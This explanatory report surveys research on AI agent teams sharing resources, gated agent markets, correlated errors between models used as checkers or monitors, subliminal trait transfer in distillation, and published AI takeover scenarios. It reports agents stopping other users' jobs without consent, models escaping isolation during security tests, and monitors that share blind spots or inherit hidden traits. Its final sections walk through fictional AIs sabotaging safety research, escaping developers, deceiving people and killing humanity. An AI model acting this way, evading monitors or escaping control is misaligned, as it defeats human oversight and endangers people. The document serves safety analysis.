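All the coders in the sepsis team worked for the same client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people who share something scarce. In each of 77 scenarios, it compared one agent serving every user (a coordinator) with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The table gives results for two of the five models tested, when agents in a team could message one another. The percentages are shares of the best possible outcome.

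| What the users share | Measure of success | Opus 5: coordinator, team | Sonnet 5: coordinator, team |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs | 64%, 30% | 32%, 12% |
| A queue for testing code before a release | Value of the fixes released | 92%, 81% | 93%, 78% |
| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 71% | 74%, 65% |
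| A group meal order or booking | One user's special request honoured | 88%, 44% | 75%, 37% |

In one of the budget scenarios, four researchers wanted 288 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models produce) from a budget of 100 million, so someone had to decide which jobs to drop. Larger teams were worse at this. With Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in teams of four took some action, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen, or on average 2.6 agents per small team and 1.6 per large team. Teams also used tokens on jobs they never finished.

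Agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 agents never did so. Groups usually finished more valuable work in the runs with interference, so a group can score highly even when its agents do things that the users would object to.

A team lead helped when it was told how to set priorities. Paliskara and colleagues added an agent with no jobs and told it to rank everyone else's by value. Teams of four and eight then did better than the coordinator. But in the hardest code-release scenario, adding a lead with no guidance cut the Opus 5 team's score from 65% to 38%. Without a lead, telling every agent the release manager's order of priorities raised the score to 97%, although that figure comes from only about five runs.

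In the group orders, another agent or the user had nearly always sent the special request to the agent placing the order, but that agent had the request in view at checkout only 47–67% of the time. The software held back incoming messages while an agent was busy, so an agent could check out before seeing them. Paliskara and colleagues reran orders that had gone wrong, adding a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Agents running Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the rule. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%.

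Written rules of conduct helped less. Opus 5 teams with these rules honoured the request in 58% of runs, up from 44%, but their agents still made changes that went against it in nearly three-quarters of runs. In more than half of the runs, agents also made claims about people that they had no evidence for. The researchers used Opus 5 itself to label these claims and did not check its labels against human judgement.

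Paliskara and colleagues also tested teams whose agents could not message one another, which is the closest either study comes to testing isolation. In the budget setting, Opus 5's score fell from 30% to 7%, and in the group orders silent teams rarely honoured the request. The silent agents still depended on one another, because they drew on the same budget or edited the same order, but they could no longer use messages to manage that dependence.

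The clinic was an exception, because silent teams there mostly did as well as teams that could talk. With Opus 5 they did better, by 81% to 70% on the runs available for both. Every agent could read and write shared patient notes, so silent agents still had a common record. When a patient's details arrived in several calls and an Opus 5 team failed to book the patient, at least one agent usually had all the facts. The agents lacked a firm rule to book the patient. When told to do so and to act on what other callers said, the Opus 5 team reached 95%, eleven points above a coordinator without those instructions.

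A coordinator looks better in these comparisons than it would in many real settings. It receives all users' requests, which rival companies would not allow, and it has no reason to favour any user. It would also be a new shared supplier, so a fault in it would affect every user at once.

### What isolation would give up

Teamwork among agents also has benefits. Paliskara and colleagues point out that a large number of agents working together produced OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They also cite experiments in which simulated consulting and software firms staffed by teams of agents were more effective than single agents, though less aligned. But in one comparison they cite, covering 260 arrangements, coordination lowered accuracy when each step of a task depended on the one before.

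Connecting agents also lets them use skills, tools and data they lack. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues describe a robot that avoids a journey by paying another robot, already near the job, to do it. A third agent, which knows where all the robots are, sells advice on whether the price is fair. Similarly, one laboratory's agent could pay to use another laboratory's simulator or private data. If agents were sealed off from one another, people would have to arrange these exchanges or do without them.

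### Markets with gates

Tomašev and colleagues want to keep such exchanges while limiting how far trouble can spread. They sort agent markets by whether someone designed them and by how freely they exchange with the human economy. They expect that, without deliberate effort, the result will be a market that nobody designed and that has few barriers between it and the human economy.

One barrier they suggest is a separate currency for agents, with rules about exchanging it for ordinary money. A crash among fast-trading agents would then reach people's bank accounts more slowly. The protection would be partial, since a firm that kept much of its wealth in the agents' currency would still lose it. A designed market could also give every user's agents the same starting budget for bidding on shared resources. That would offset some of rich users' advantage, but not all of it, because more capable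 agents tend to negotiate better deals.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Distributional AGI Safety* that general intelligence might first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. To write a financial report, for example, one agent could find company filings, another could extract the figures, a third could analyse them and a fourth could direct the rest. If a network could complete almost any task this way, each agent might still pass its own safety tests, and people might not notice that the network as a whole had become generally intelligent. They therefore want monitors to look for groups of agents that regularly solve problems no member could solve alone.

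Tomašev and colleagues' plan allows agents to reach the outside world only through monitored gates. Agents would get outside data from approved sources rather than the open web, and a person would check payments, messages and code before they took effect. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that every gate that makes the market useful is also a possible way out. They also worry that agents could overwhelm the reviewers. A reviewer who spends one minute on each decision can check 480 in an eight-hour shift, and a busy group of agents could exceed that number in seconds. Reviewers could therefore check only a few important kinds of action, and software would have to handle the rest.

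Inside the market, barriers would separate agents with different functions. An agent that runs code would have to use a slower, monitored channel to call one that retrieves data. Automatic circuit breakers would respond to signs such as a sudden jump in transactions. They would first raise fees or slow down the agents involved, and in an emergency they would pause all non-essential activity.

No experiment has yet tested this whole plan, but the results from the smaller teams bear on parts of it. The rule that blocked checkout until an agent had read its messages is a simple gate, and it worked better than written advice. The results from the silent teams suggest that barriers between agents that share a resource can block the messages they need to share it well. Barriers also do little against collusion through prices, since buyers and sellers have to see prices for a market to work. To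 counter such collusion, Tomašev and colleagues propose searching transactions for suspicious patterns and requiring agents to pay a deposit that they forfeit if they cheat.

A barrier also has to withstand agents that are good at getting round it. In July 2026, AI models that were supposed to be cut off from the internet during OpenAI's internal security tests communicated through unauthorised channels and reached other organisations' systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Tomašev and colleagues want several layers of defence so that one can stop what another misses. The layers add much less protection if they tend to fail together, which is a real possibility when the same model runs both the agents and their monitors.

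Competition is another obstacle. Safety checks use computing power and time, so careful agents may lose customers to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that safety certificates will let careful agents charge more, but admit that it is hard to estimate the risks of a complex task in advance. A market operator could instead refuse uncertified agents, but this would work only if their owners had no market with looser rules to move to.

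Connections between agents also make an agent harder to stop. By the time someone shuts it down, it may have handed parts of its task to agents with other owners, and those agents will carry on. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the market track every delegated task, so that an authorised person can halt the whole chain. The authorised person would probably have to work for the market's operator or a regulator, because the owner of the first agent has no authority over the others.

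## Whether different models make the same mistakes

A company that has one AI model check another's work, or buys from two AI providers in case one is wrong, gains little from the second model if both make the same mistakes. Different models make the same mistakes more often than they would by chance. Researchers disagree about whether this happens because the models are alike or because some questions are hard.

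### The arithmetic of two checkers

Suppose two checkers each miss a share *p* of the faults in some piece of work. The correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0 if a miss by one checker does not change the chance that the other misses too, and 1 if they miss exactly the same faults. The share of faults that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the share of errors that two independent checkers would both miss, and the second is the share that correlation adds. The table shows the total when each checker misses 10% of errors.

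| ρ | Calculation | Share that both miss | Out of 1,000 faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 + 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 + 0.045 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 | 0.01 + 0.09 | 10% | 100 |

If two checkers each miss 10% of faults, a correlation of only 0.11 between their misses doubles the number of faults that both miss, compared with independent checkers. Making the checkers more accurate can help more than making their misses less correlated. At a correlation of 0.3, both checkers miss 3.7% of faults. Halving the correlation lowers this to about 2.4%, while halving each checker's miss rate lowers it to about 1.7%.

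Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true and counted how often both models in a pair accepted the same false claim. In some tests they used a simple classifier to read a model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its written answer. With one type of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was similar, at 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. With another type of classifier, the shares were 8.4% and 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a firm would do better to test a particular pair on its own work than to rely on picking two different brands.

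Such a test normally requires someone who knows the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues suggest a partial solution: ask both models about opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share a mistake, and nobody has to know which claim is true. In written answers, this method found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the test. It misses errors where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

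### How often models agree on a wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They used answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. On the first, where most questions have ten options, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, where questions have four options, the average was 60%, compared with 33% at random.

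This figure leaves out how often both models are wrong, so it is not the ρ in the formula. It matters to anyone who treats agreement as a sign that an answer is right. If two models are both wrong on 20% of questions and agree on 60% of those, they give the same wrong answer on 12% of all questions. If they chose at random among three wrong options, that would be under 7%.

On the larger leaderboard, other things being equal, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same architecture about 8 points more often. Accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often than inaccurate ones, even when different companies had made them. A firm that chose the most accurate of these models would therefore get the ones whose mistakes were most similar.

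Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, then simulated a market in which every firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Many of these rejections may be reasonable, since 20 good recruiters would also agree that some people don't suit the job. But if the models all rate an applicant too low, applying to other firms won't help.

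AI judges are a more direct test of one model checking another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. To measure how alike two models were, they devised a score called CAPA, which is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

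Two models that each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right will agree on 82% of them by chance (both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%). If they actually agree on 91%, CAPA is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. For multiple-choice questions, the score also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84, partly because accurate models resemble accurate judges and also deserve higher marks. After allowing for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model passed 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a larger Llama model, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

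Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models, only in pairs from different developers, and found that CAPA rose with accuracy. Newer models make fewer mistakes than any of these, which helps a firm that uses two newer models. But if the trend has continued, those two models will have a larger proportion of their remaining mistakes in common.

### Hard questions can make models look alike

Two models can fail together without sharing a flaw. Suppose 80% of faults are obvious and every checker catches them, while the other 20% are subtle and each checker independently catches half of them. Each checker then misses 10% of all faults. Both miss a quarter of the subtle ones, or 5% of the total, so the correlation between their misses, ρ, is (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.44. The checkers look strongly correlated even though one checker's result on any particular fault has no bearing on the other's.

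Zinner (2026, *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*) tried to remove this effect from results for 395 models on 27,842 questions. Before any adjustment, the median CAPA was 0.498. Zinner then used a standard statistical method from exam research, which estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. The median correlation left over was −0.018, which is close to zero. The two figures come from different measures, so they are not strictly comparable, and only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had answered enough of the same questions to compare. When ten models answered 1,500 new questions, a small positive dependence between model families (0.068) remained after the adjustment.

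Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) had reached a similar result in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, using data from the same two leaderboards as Kim and colleagues. Garg worked on both papers. Once the team allowed for difficulty, the correlations shrank greatly and some became slightly negative.

But Jo and colleagues also explain why this kind of adjustment can remove too much. It infers a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong, so if every model had learned the same false fact from the same websites, it would just count the question as hard. When they ran the adjustment on OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed to have almost nothing in common. The similarity appeared only as they added models from other companies. On the larger leaderboard, they also found that models clustered more by developer than by the subjects they were good at, so some of the similarity there is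 probably real.

One way to avoid the problem is to let people decide which questions are hard. Guneet Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used questions about everyday language that 100 people had each answered, and treated the majority's answer as correct. Nine models from seven families answered 1,000 of them. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine votes worth about as much as two independent ones:

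9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy should have reached about 94%. How much people disagreed about a question explained only 7% of that shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer breakdown. This is good evidence that question difficulty doesn't fully explain the shortfall, but a question can be easy for people and hard for language models, and human disagreement would not reveal that kind of difficulty.

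The later studies therefore cast doubt on the cause the earlier ones suggested, but a second checker is no more useful as a result. In the example with the subtle faults, 5% get past both checkers whatever the cause. The cause does affect the choice of remedy. If the faults are hard for any model, the firm needs a better checker or another method, such as running the code or asking a specialist. If the models share a false belief, a model with different training might catch what they miss.

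Asking more models does not solve either problem by itself. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that any system that picks one model's answer will fail whenever all of its models are wrong, and can fail even when one of them is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on Colombian law. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so the wrong answer often won the vote.

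Two models whose errors are weakly correlated on ordinary questions may still fail together under attack. When Zinner gave models instructions that severely contradicted each other, joint failures became more than four times as common. An AI agent that wanted to get something past its monitor would also time its attempts deliberately.

### Where the likeness comes from

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so many models can learn the same mistake if it is common on the web. The Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* also cites similar architectures and training techniques, and warns that systems built on different models can therefore have the same blind spots.

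Models also learn from one another. Text written by other models is a standard part of training, according to *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher", often to get a smaller and cheaper model with similar abilities. The student can pick up the teacher's errors along with its skills.

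Many products also share a base model, which each company adapts and sells under its own name, and customers may not be able to tell. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model, text-unicorn, and a model from the company Writer, palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public statement that the two were related. By comparison, two Llama models, one built from the other, agreed on 97%. A common origin is the obvious explanation for the Google and Writer models, though the figures alone don't prove it. A firm that buys from two providers should therefore ask which base model each one uses and whether they share a cloud supplier.

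### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also pick up a teacher's traits from data that seems to have nothing to do with them. They called this subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment in these steps:

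1. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, such as the panda.
2. They had it continue thousands of sequences of random numbers, and discarded any reply that contained something else.
3. They trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the sequences.
4. They asked this student to name its favourite animal.

For several animals, including the panda, the student named the teacher's favourite more often than a control student did, although it had seen only the teacher's numbers. Cloud and colleagues had also passed on misaligned behaviour through unrelated data. In one case, where the teacher's favourite was Donald Trump, a Qwen student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Reading the data would probably not have revealed the problem, since a simple classifier could barely distinguish the panda teacher's numbers from ordinary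 ones.

The effect is also unreliable. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost none of it in Ministral, and Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers with a preference for those animals. The standard experiment uses a teacher and a student with the same base model, and *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes this condition in its description of the effect. Dong and colleagues found some transfer between model families, but it was noisier.

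*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small add-on to them. In the paper's experiments, the effect disappeared when all the weights were trained instead. It also usually required the same system prompt in training and testing. With the same prompt, one student model's rate of naming wolves rose from 9% to as much as 50%, but with no prompt in testing it stayed at about 13%.

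If Nief and colleagues are right, developers who retrain whole models face less risk than those who use LoRA. With LoRA, the risk may grow with the amount of training data. Dong and colleagues used it to train students on unrelated output from a teacher that had been given an "evil" system prompt. The students gave unsafe answers to 11% of test questions after 10,000 examples and to 34% after 40,000, compared with 2% for a control. A developer who tested only a small sample of the data could miss most of the effect. Egan and colleagues offer a partial defence, a way to find the hidden trait in the changes to a student's weights without knowing what to look for. In benchmark tests, it recovered the animal preferences and could suppress them.

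Oversight is most at risk when a developer builds an agent and its monitor from the same base model and trains one on the other's output. The monitor could then acquire the trait it is supposed to catch, and enough such monitors would push a population past Mohseni's tipping point.

### AI wealth managers that sell together

Shared mistakes could do more damage when AI systems act on their conclusions at the same time. Saurabh Kohli's *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (October 2026) simulates AI agents that manage ordinary people's investments. The simulation is meant to separate two possible causes of a joint sell-off: most agents use one company's model, and all of them follow similar automatic rules.

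Each simulated client has an agent that trades 20 large American stocks, with price movements resampled from 1990–2022. Each agent predicts which stocks will do well, relying partly on its provider's model. The largest provider serves 80.5% of clients, matching one company's share of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. The agents also check their clients' risk every day. Half of them sell when prices swing more than usual, and 30% halve their client's holdings after a loss of more than 15%.

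Saurabh Kohli calculates that the agents' opinions are only about as varied as those of two independent investors, however many clients there are. Splitting the clients among countless small providers would raise the equivalent number of independent investors only to 3.5. In the simulation, 60% of the variation in opinions comes from the models rather than from clients' circumstances, and 48% of the variation from the models is common to every provider's model, so the limit is 1 / (0.6 × 0.48).

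In the simulation, such uniform opinions did not cause market crashes. An agent that likes one stock usually sells another to buy it, so shared opinions mostly move money between stocks. The automatic rules, by contrast, make agents sell everything at once. Kohli measured how far the agents' own trading pushed down the market over five days in the worst 1% of cases. The drop was 1.4% when agents managed 5% of the market and 2.2% when they managed 15%. It was 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with older automated advisers that held the same opinions but reviewed each client once a month, on staggered dates.

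The table shows how much various changes altered this worst-case selling.

| Change | Effect on worst-case selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | No measurable effect (+0.2%) |
| More personal advice | +3% to +6% |
| Spread each trade over five days | −24% |
| Limit the agents' trading on heavy days | −35% |
| Give agents different settings for their risk rules | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

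The three changes together had no measurable cost to clients. In a replay of the 2020 crash without them, agents managing 10% of the market deepened a 40% fall by 8.6 percentage points. With the changes, the extra fall was about 2.5 points, though the runs varied widely. In a replay of the slower 2008 crisis, the agents sold early and bought back before the end, and the market's lowest point was slightly higher than it was without the agents.

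An error in one provider's model did much more harm when that provider served most clients. Kohli made one provider's agents too pessimistic for five days, as might happen if someone tampered with their news feed. The market fell by 1.05% when that provider served 80% of clients and by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. Diversity gave no protection when every provider received the same false news, and the market fell by about 1.2% in either case.

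Kohli also blames concentration for crowding, in which many clients buy or sell the same stock at once. The simulation supports this less well. When agents acted cautiously on their opinions, moving to ten equal providers reduced crowding by about 1%, which is within the margin of error. When they acted more boldly, it reduced crowding by about 5%. More personal advice reduced it further, by 10% and 15% respectively. Since models from different providers share many of their opinions, changing the provider may not change the advice much.

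The simulated agents are simple rules rather than language models, and no investors step in to buy when prices fall too far, as some would in a real market. The clean division between concentration and automation is also partly an assumption, because Kohli gives every provider's clients the same mix of risk rules. If each provider's model chose the rules for its own clients, a dominant provider could make most of the market's agents sell on the same signal, and splitting up its business might reduce market-wide selling too.

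## Takeover scenarios checked for what each step needs

Takeover means AI systems gaining decisive power over humanity against its will. Two detailed scenarios of how this might happen came out in 2025. In both, the AI depends on people for most of the story, so somebody could refuse to help at nearly every step.

### Two stories, step by step

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors, describes a fictional company called OpenBrain whose models, Agent-1 to Agent-5, gradually take over its research. The scenario has two endings. In one, OpenBrain slows down and people keep control of AI, though a small group may end up with most of the power. In the other, which the table follows, the race continues.

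| Step | What the AI needs | Who supplies it | Could they withhold it? | What happens in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automate AI research (2026 to mid-2027) | Chips, training tasks, judgement about what to try | OpenBrain's staff, investors and paid workers | Yes. In June 2027 research would still slow by half without the human researchers. | The staff work longer hours to keep up. |
| Stay in use after monitors catch Agent-4 sabotaging safety research (autumn 2027) | Permission | A committee of company and government representatives | Yes, by going back to Agent-3 | The committee votes 6–4 to carry on, because a Chinese rival is two months behind. |
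| Gain influence over the government (late 2027) | Access and trust | Company leaders, officials, the president | Yes. They could still "pull the plug". | They follow Agent-5's advice and turn down a Chinese offer to pause. |
| Build factories and robots (2028–29) | Labour, money, land, materials | Displaced workers, investors, the US and Chinese governments | Only if many of them acted together | High pay attracts the workers, and each government fears the other. |
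| Avoid a war with China's AI (2028–29) | The other AI's agreement | The Chinese AI | Yes | The two AIs design a joint successor that serves them both, and people take it for a peace deal. |
| Remove people (2030) | Nothing from people | Its own robots and factories | No | The AI kills humanity with biological weapons. |

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a shorter story about an AI called Sable. They offer it as an illustration and expect the real details to differ.

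| Step | What the AI needs | Who supplies it | Could they withhold it? | What happens in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave its developer's control | Outside computers, and nobody noticing | The developer and the computers' owners | Yes, if they noticed | A copy of Sable runs in secret. |
| Act in the world | Money, computing power, human hands | People it pays, deceives or pressures | Yes, but few know whom they are working for | Sable gathers resources and hinders rival AI projects. |
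| Get the machines it lacks | More computing power and robots | Governments and firms, during a pandemic that Sable started | Only by giving up treatments and labour | Survivors rely on AI for medicine and on robots to replace the dead. |
| Do without people | Its own industry | Machines | No | Sable becomes far more intelligent, and humanity dies out. |

Sable escapes from its developer, while Agent-4 stays and sabotages the company's research so that the next model will serve Agent-4. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that Agent-4 stays because a few companies own most of the world's AI chips, so an escaped AI would soon fall behind the AIs still inside them. The more widely it spread, the more likely somebody would notice. An AI that stays can gain control of the company and then of the government that listens to it. Lifland thinks escape makes most sense for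 an AI that expects to be replaced and can't pass its goals on to its successor.

If Lifland is right, the need for chips keeps a misaligned AI where its developer can switch it off. That is much better than the situation in the RAND study, where copies had already spread around the world, but it helps only if the developer looks for signs of trouble and acts on them.

### How far the early steps have gone

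The research automation described in the *AI 2027* scenario is already under way, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate that progress has run at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. They consider the scenario's early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", very accurate. The next chapter, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate, because China does not seem to have merged its AI projects.

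Writing most of the code is not the same as doing most of the research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the speed-up of Anthropic's researchers with a standard formula from economics:

U = M^β

Here U is the gain in research output, M is how many times as much code the researchers produce with AI, and β is the share of their time they spend coding. If they produce eight times as much code and spend half their time coding, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. If every project needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, coding eight times as fast would make the whole job only 1.8 times as fast (1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8)). Even instant coding would only double the speed, and the people who choose the experiments and interpret the results would keep their leverage.

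Lifland and colleagues forecast when the leading AI company will depend more on AI than on its human software engineers, in the sense that it would rather lose all of them than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo guesses that this will happen when AI makes engineers 20 times as fast. He thinks the speed-up was about 2 times in August 2026, and that the amount above 1 doubles every five months. That amount would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, which gives May 2028. Anthropic's own staff put their speed-up at 4 times on average in April. Starting from that figure in August would bring the date forward to about September 2027, but people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

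The forecasts have moved in both directions. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that the authors' median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035 when the scenario came out, although 2027 was the single most likely year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down.

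The physical steps are much further off. By the end of 2028 in the scenario, the new factories make a million robots a month, or 12 million a year. The world now installs a little over half a million industrial robots a year, so output would have to grow more than twentyfold. That number is not absurd in itself, since carmakers build several times as many vehicles a year, but the scenario reaches it in about a year, with superintelligent AI directing the construction, and needs robots far more versatile than today's factory arms.

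### Would an AI kill people it needs?

AI Impacts argued that an AI that killed everyone would soon lose its power supply. Both stories are mostly consistent with this. Agent-5 and its successor are in control from the end of 2027 but don't kill people on a large scale until 2030. Lifland told AXRP that the AIs wait mainly to make sure their industry can run without people, and that they lose little by waiting once people are very unlikely to take back control.

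An AI that needs human workers could still do without most people long before it could do without all of them. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people, and fifty million would be about 0.6% of the world's population. The real number is higher because those workers also need farmers and doctors. Sable's pandemic leaves enough survivors to keep industry going. Lifland mentions another scenario, in which an AI starts a pandemic and gives the vaccine only to countries that agree to help it.

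The argument also assumes that the AI has something to lose and knows what it needs. An AI that expects its developer to delete it next week might prefer a 5% chance of survival to none. An AI might also kill everyone because it wrongly believes that it can run the power stations without people, and then stop soon afterwards when the power fails.

An AI that no longer needed people might still leave them alive. Lifland thinks it less than 50% likely that a misaligned AI would kill everyone, because keeping people alive would only slightly slow its industry, so even a very slight concern for them might be enough to make it do so. He also thinks the AI might spare people as its side of an unspoken bargain with distant aliens who care about them.

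### Could a few chips and robots rebuild industry?

An AI would need people for a shorter time if it could restart industry from very little. Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, expects that a future AI may need only about one chip to match a human mind. In the comments under his essay *Foom & Doom* (2025), he and a reader argued about what such an AI could do alone.

Byrnes imagines that everyone suddenly dies, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, with one chip, a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots build more robots from spare parts and collect more chips and panels from empty buildings, and each set runs another copy of the AI. Solar panels last about 30 years, and Byrnes thinks carefully kept chips could last for decades, so the copies would have plenty of time to learn how to make new chips. They could also use a much simpler method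 than people do. Human chipmakers need fast machines to make a profit, but an AI with no competitors could fill warehouses with slow machines that are easier to build.

The reader objected that the grid would collapse within days and the machines would fail within weeks or months. Byrnes pointed out that the AI in his scenario didn't use the grid. The reader then agreed that the AI could rebuild, though painfully and slowly.

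Power looks like the easier part. A data-centre chip uses about 700 watts, and a 400-watt solar panel averages perhaps 70 watts over day and night, so each chip would need about ten panels and some batteries. Not counting cooling, the sixteen chips that run the largest Llama 3 model would need about 160 panels, and many warehouses have that many on their roofs.

Robots are the harder part. Their number grows only if Yudkowsky's *k*, here the number of other robots each one builds or repairs before it breaks for good, is above 1. Suppose a robot lasts 1,000 hours and making another takes 2,000 hours of robot work. Then *k* is 0.5, and two robots would lead to only four in all, counting the original two. If each lasted 4,000 hours, *k* would be 2 and their number would grow until they ran out of parts. Nobody has measured *k* for robots working without human help, but it must be far below 1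 today.

Byrnes is probably right about the AI he describes, and that weakens AI Impacts' argument in the long run. But no AI in 2026 has robots that can keep one another working. His example also has no human survivors, whereas an AI that had killed only most people might face interference from the rest.

### Does an AI's need for people keep them in control?

In Kokotajlo and Lifland's scenario, December 2027 is the last month in which people have a plausible chance of keeping control. The AI still needs people's labour for at least another year. Power-station crews, builders and investors could all stop it during that time, but they don't. The builders earn excellent wages, the investors make fortunes, and the officials get better advice than they have ever had. Byrnes makes a similar point about Stalin, who depended on the work of millions of Soviet citizens and ruled them anyway.

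The scenario makes this easier by assuming that one company is far ahead and that its AI is better at politics than any person. Lifland now thinks a close race between several companies is more likely, which would give people other AI systems to turn to. But the basic point doesn't depend on superintelligence, as the position of foreign workers in the United Arab Emirates shows. People in Berlin could defeat Kapp's coup because they knew what he was doing and many refused to cooperate at once. A well-paid builder has no reason to refuse work on a robot factory if he doesn't know it has another purpose.

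An AI's need for people may even give it a reason to control them. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) describes a "Goldilocks zone" in which an AI is strong enough to overpower people but still has something to gain from their work or to fear from their resistance. A weaker AI could not control them, and a much stronger one might have no reason to. Even an AI inside the zone might prefer to trade, because force is risky when people would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled.

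Bales also asks whether people must lose power whenever AI gains it, which depends on the kind of power. Someone who finds a cure for cancer gains wealth and can do more, but the patients can do more too. Illegitimate power over other people, however, comes at their expense. An AI that becomes more capable gains the first kind of power, so people lose out only if something else also happens, such as the AI using its abilities to control them or taking the land and energy they depend on. Bales thinks an AI is likely to take these resources mainly if it has vast, open-ended goals, and considers the evidence for such goals speculative.

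People can also lose one kind of power and keep another. In the scenario's 2029, most diseases have cures and nearly everyone has a luxurious income, so people can still build good lives for themselves. But they no longer influence where civilisation is going. Bales calls this loss disenfranchisement, and it would not show up in statistics on health and income.

### Will people hand over important systems willingly?

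*Takeover Not Required*, an essay by one author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that AI will not have to seize power grids or financial systems, because people will gladly put it in charge of them. Its example is two investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One firm has a team study every recommendation before acting on it, and the other follows the AI blindly. If the AI reliably beats human traders, the second firm can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day and will earn far more.

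The essay also argues that people will find it hard to give up AI once they rely on it. If AI helps a hospital save 200 patients a week instead of 100, removing it will look like killing 100 people a week. In 1931 the US government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes in memory of Thomas Edison. After an outcry over the cost and danger, President Hoover led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights instead. A shutdown to stop a dangerous AI would last much longer, and many people would not believe the AI was dangerous.

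The prediction that people will hand systems over to AI has held up well. The Pentagon put Claude into systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence, and Moltbook's users gave agents access to their own files and accounts. The claim that competition rewards carelessness is less certain. In August 2012, faulty automated software lost the trading firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes, and the firm soon needed a rescue. Careless firms lose out to competitors when their failures are quick and obvious, but a firm would not lose out for trusting an AI that behaved perfectly until it no longer had to.

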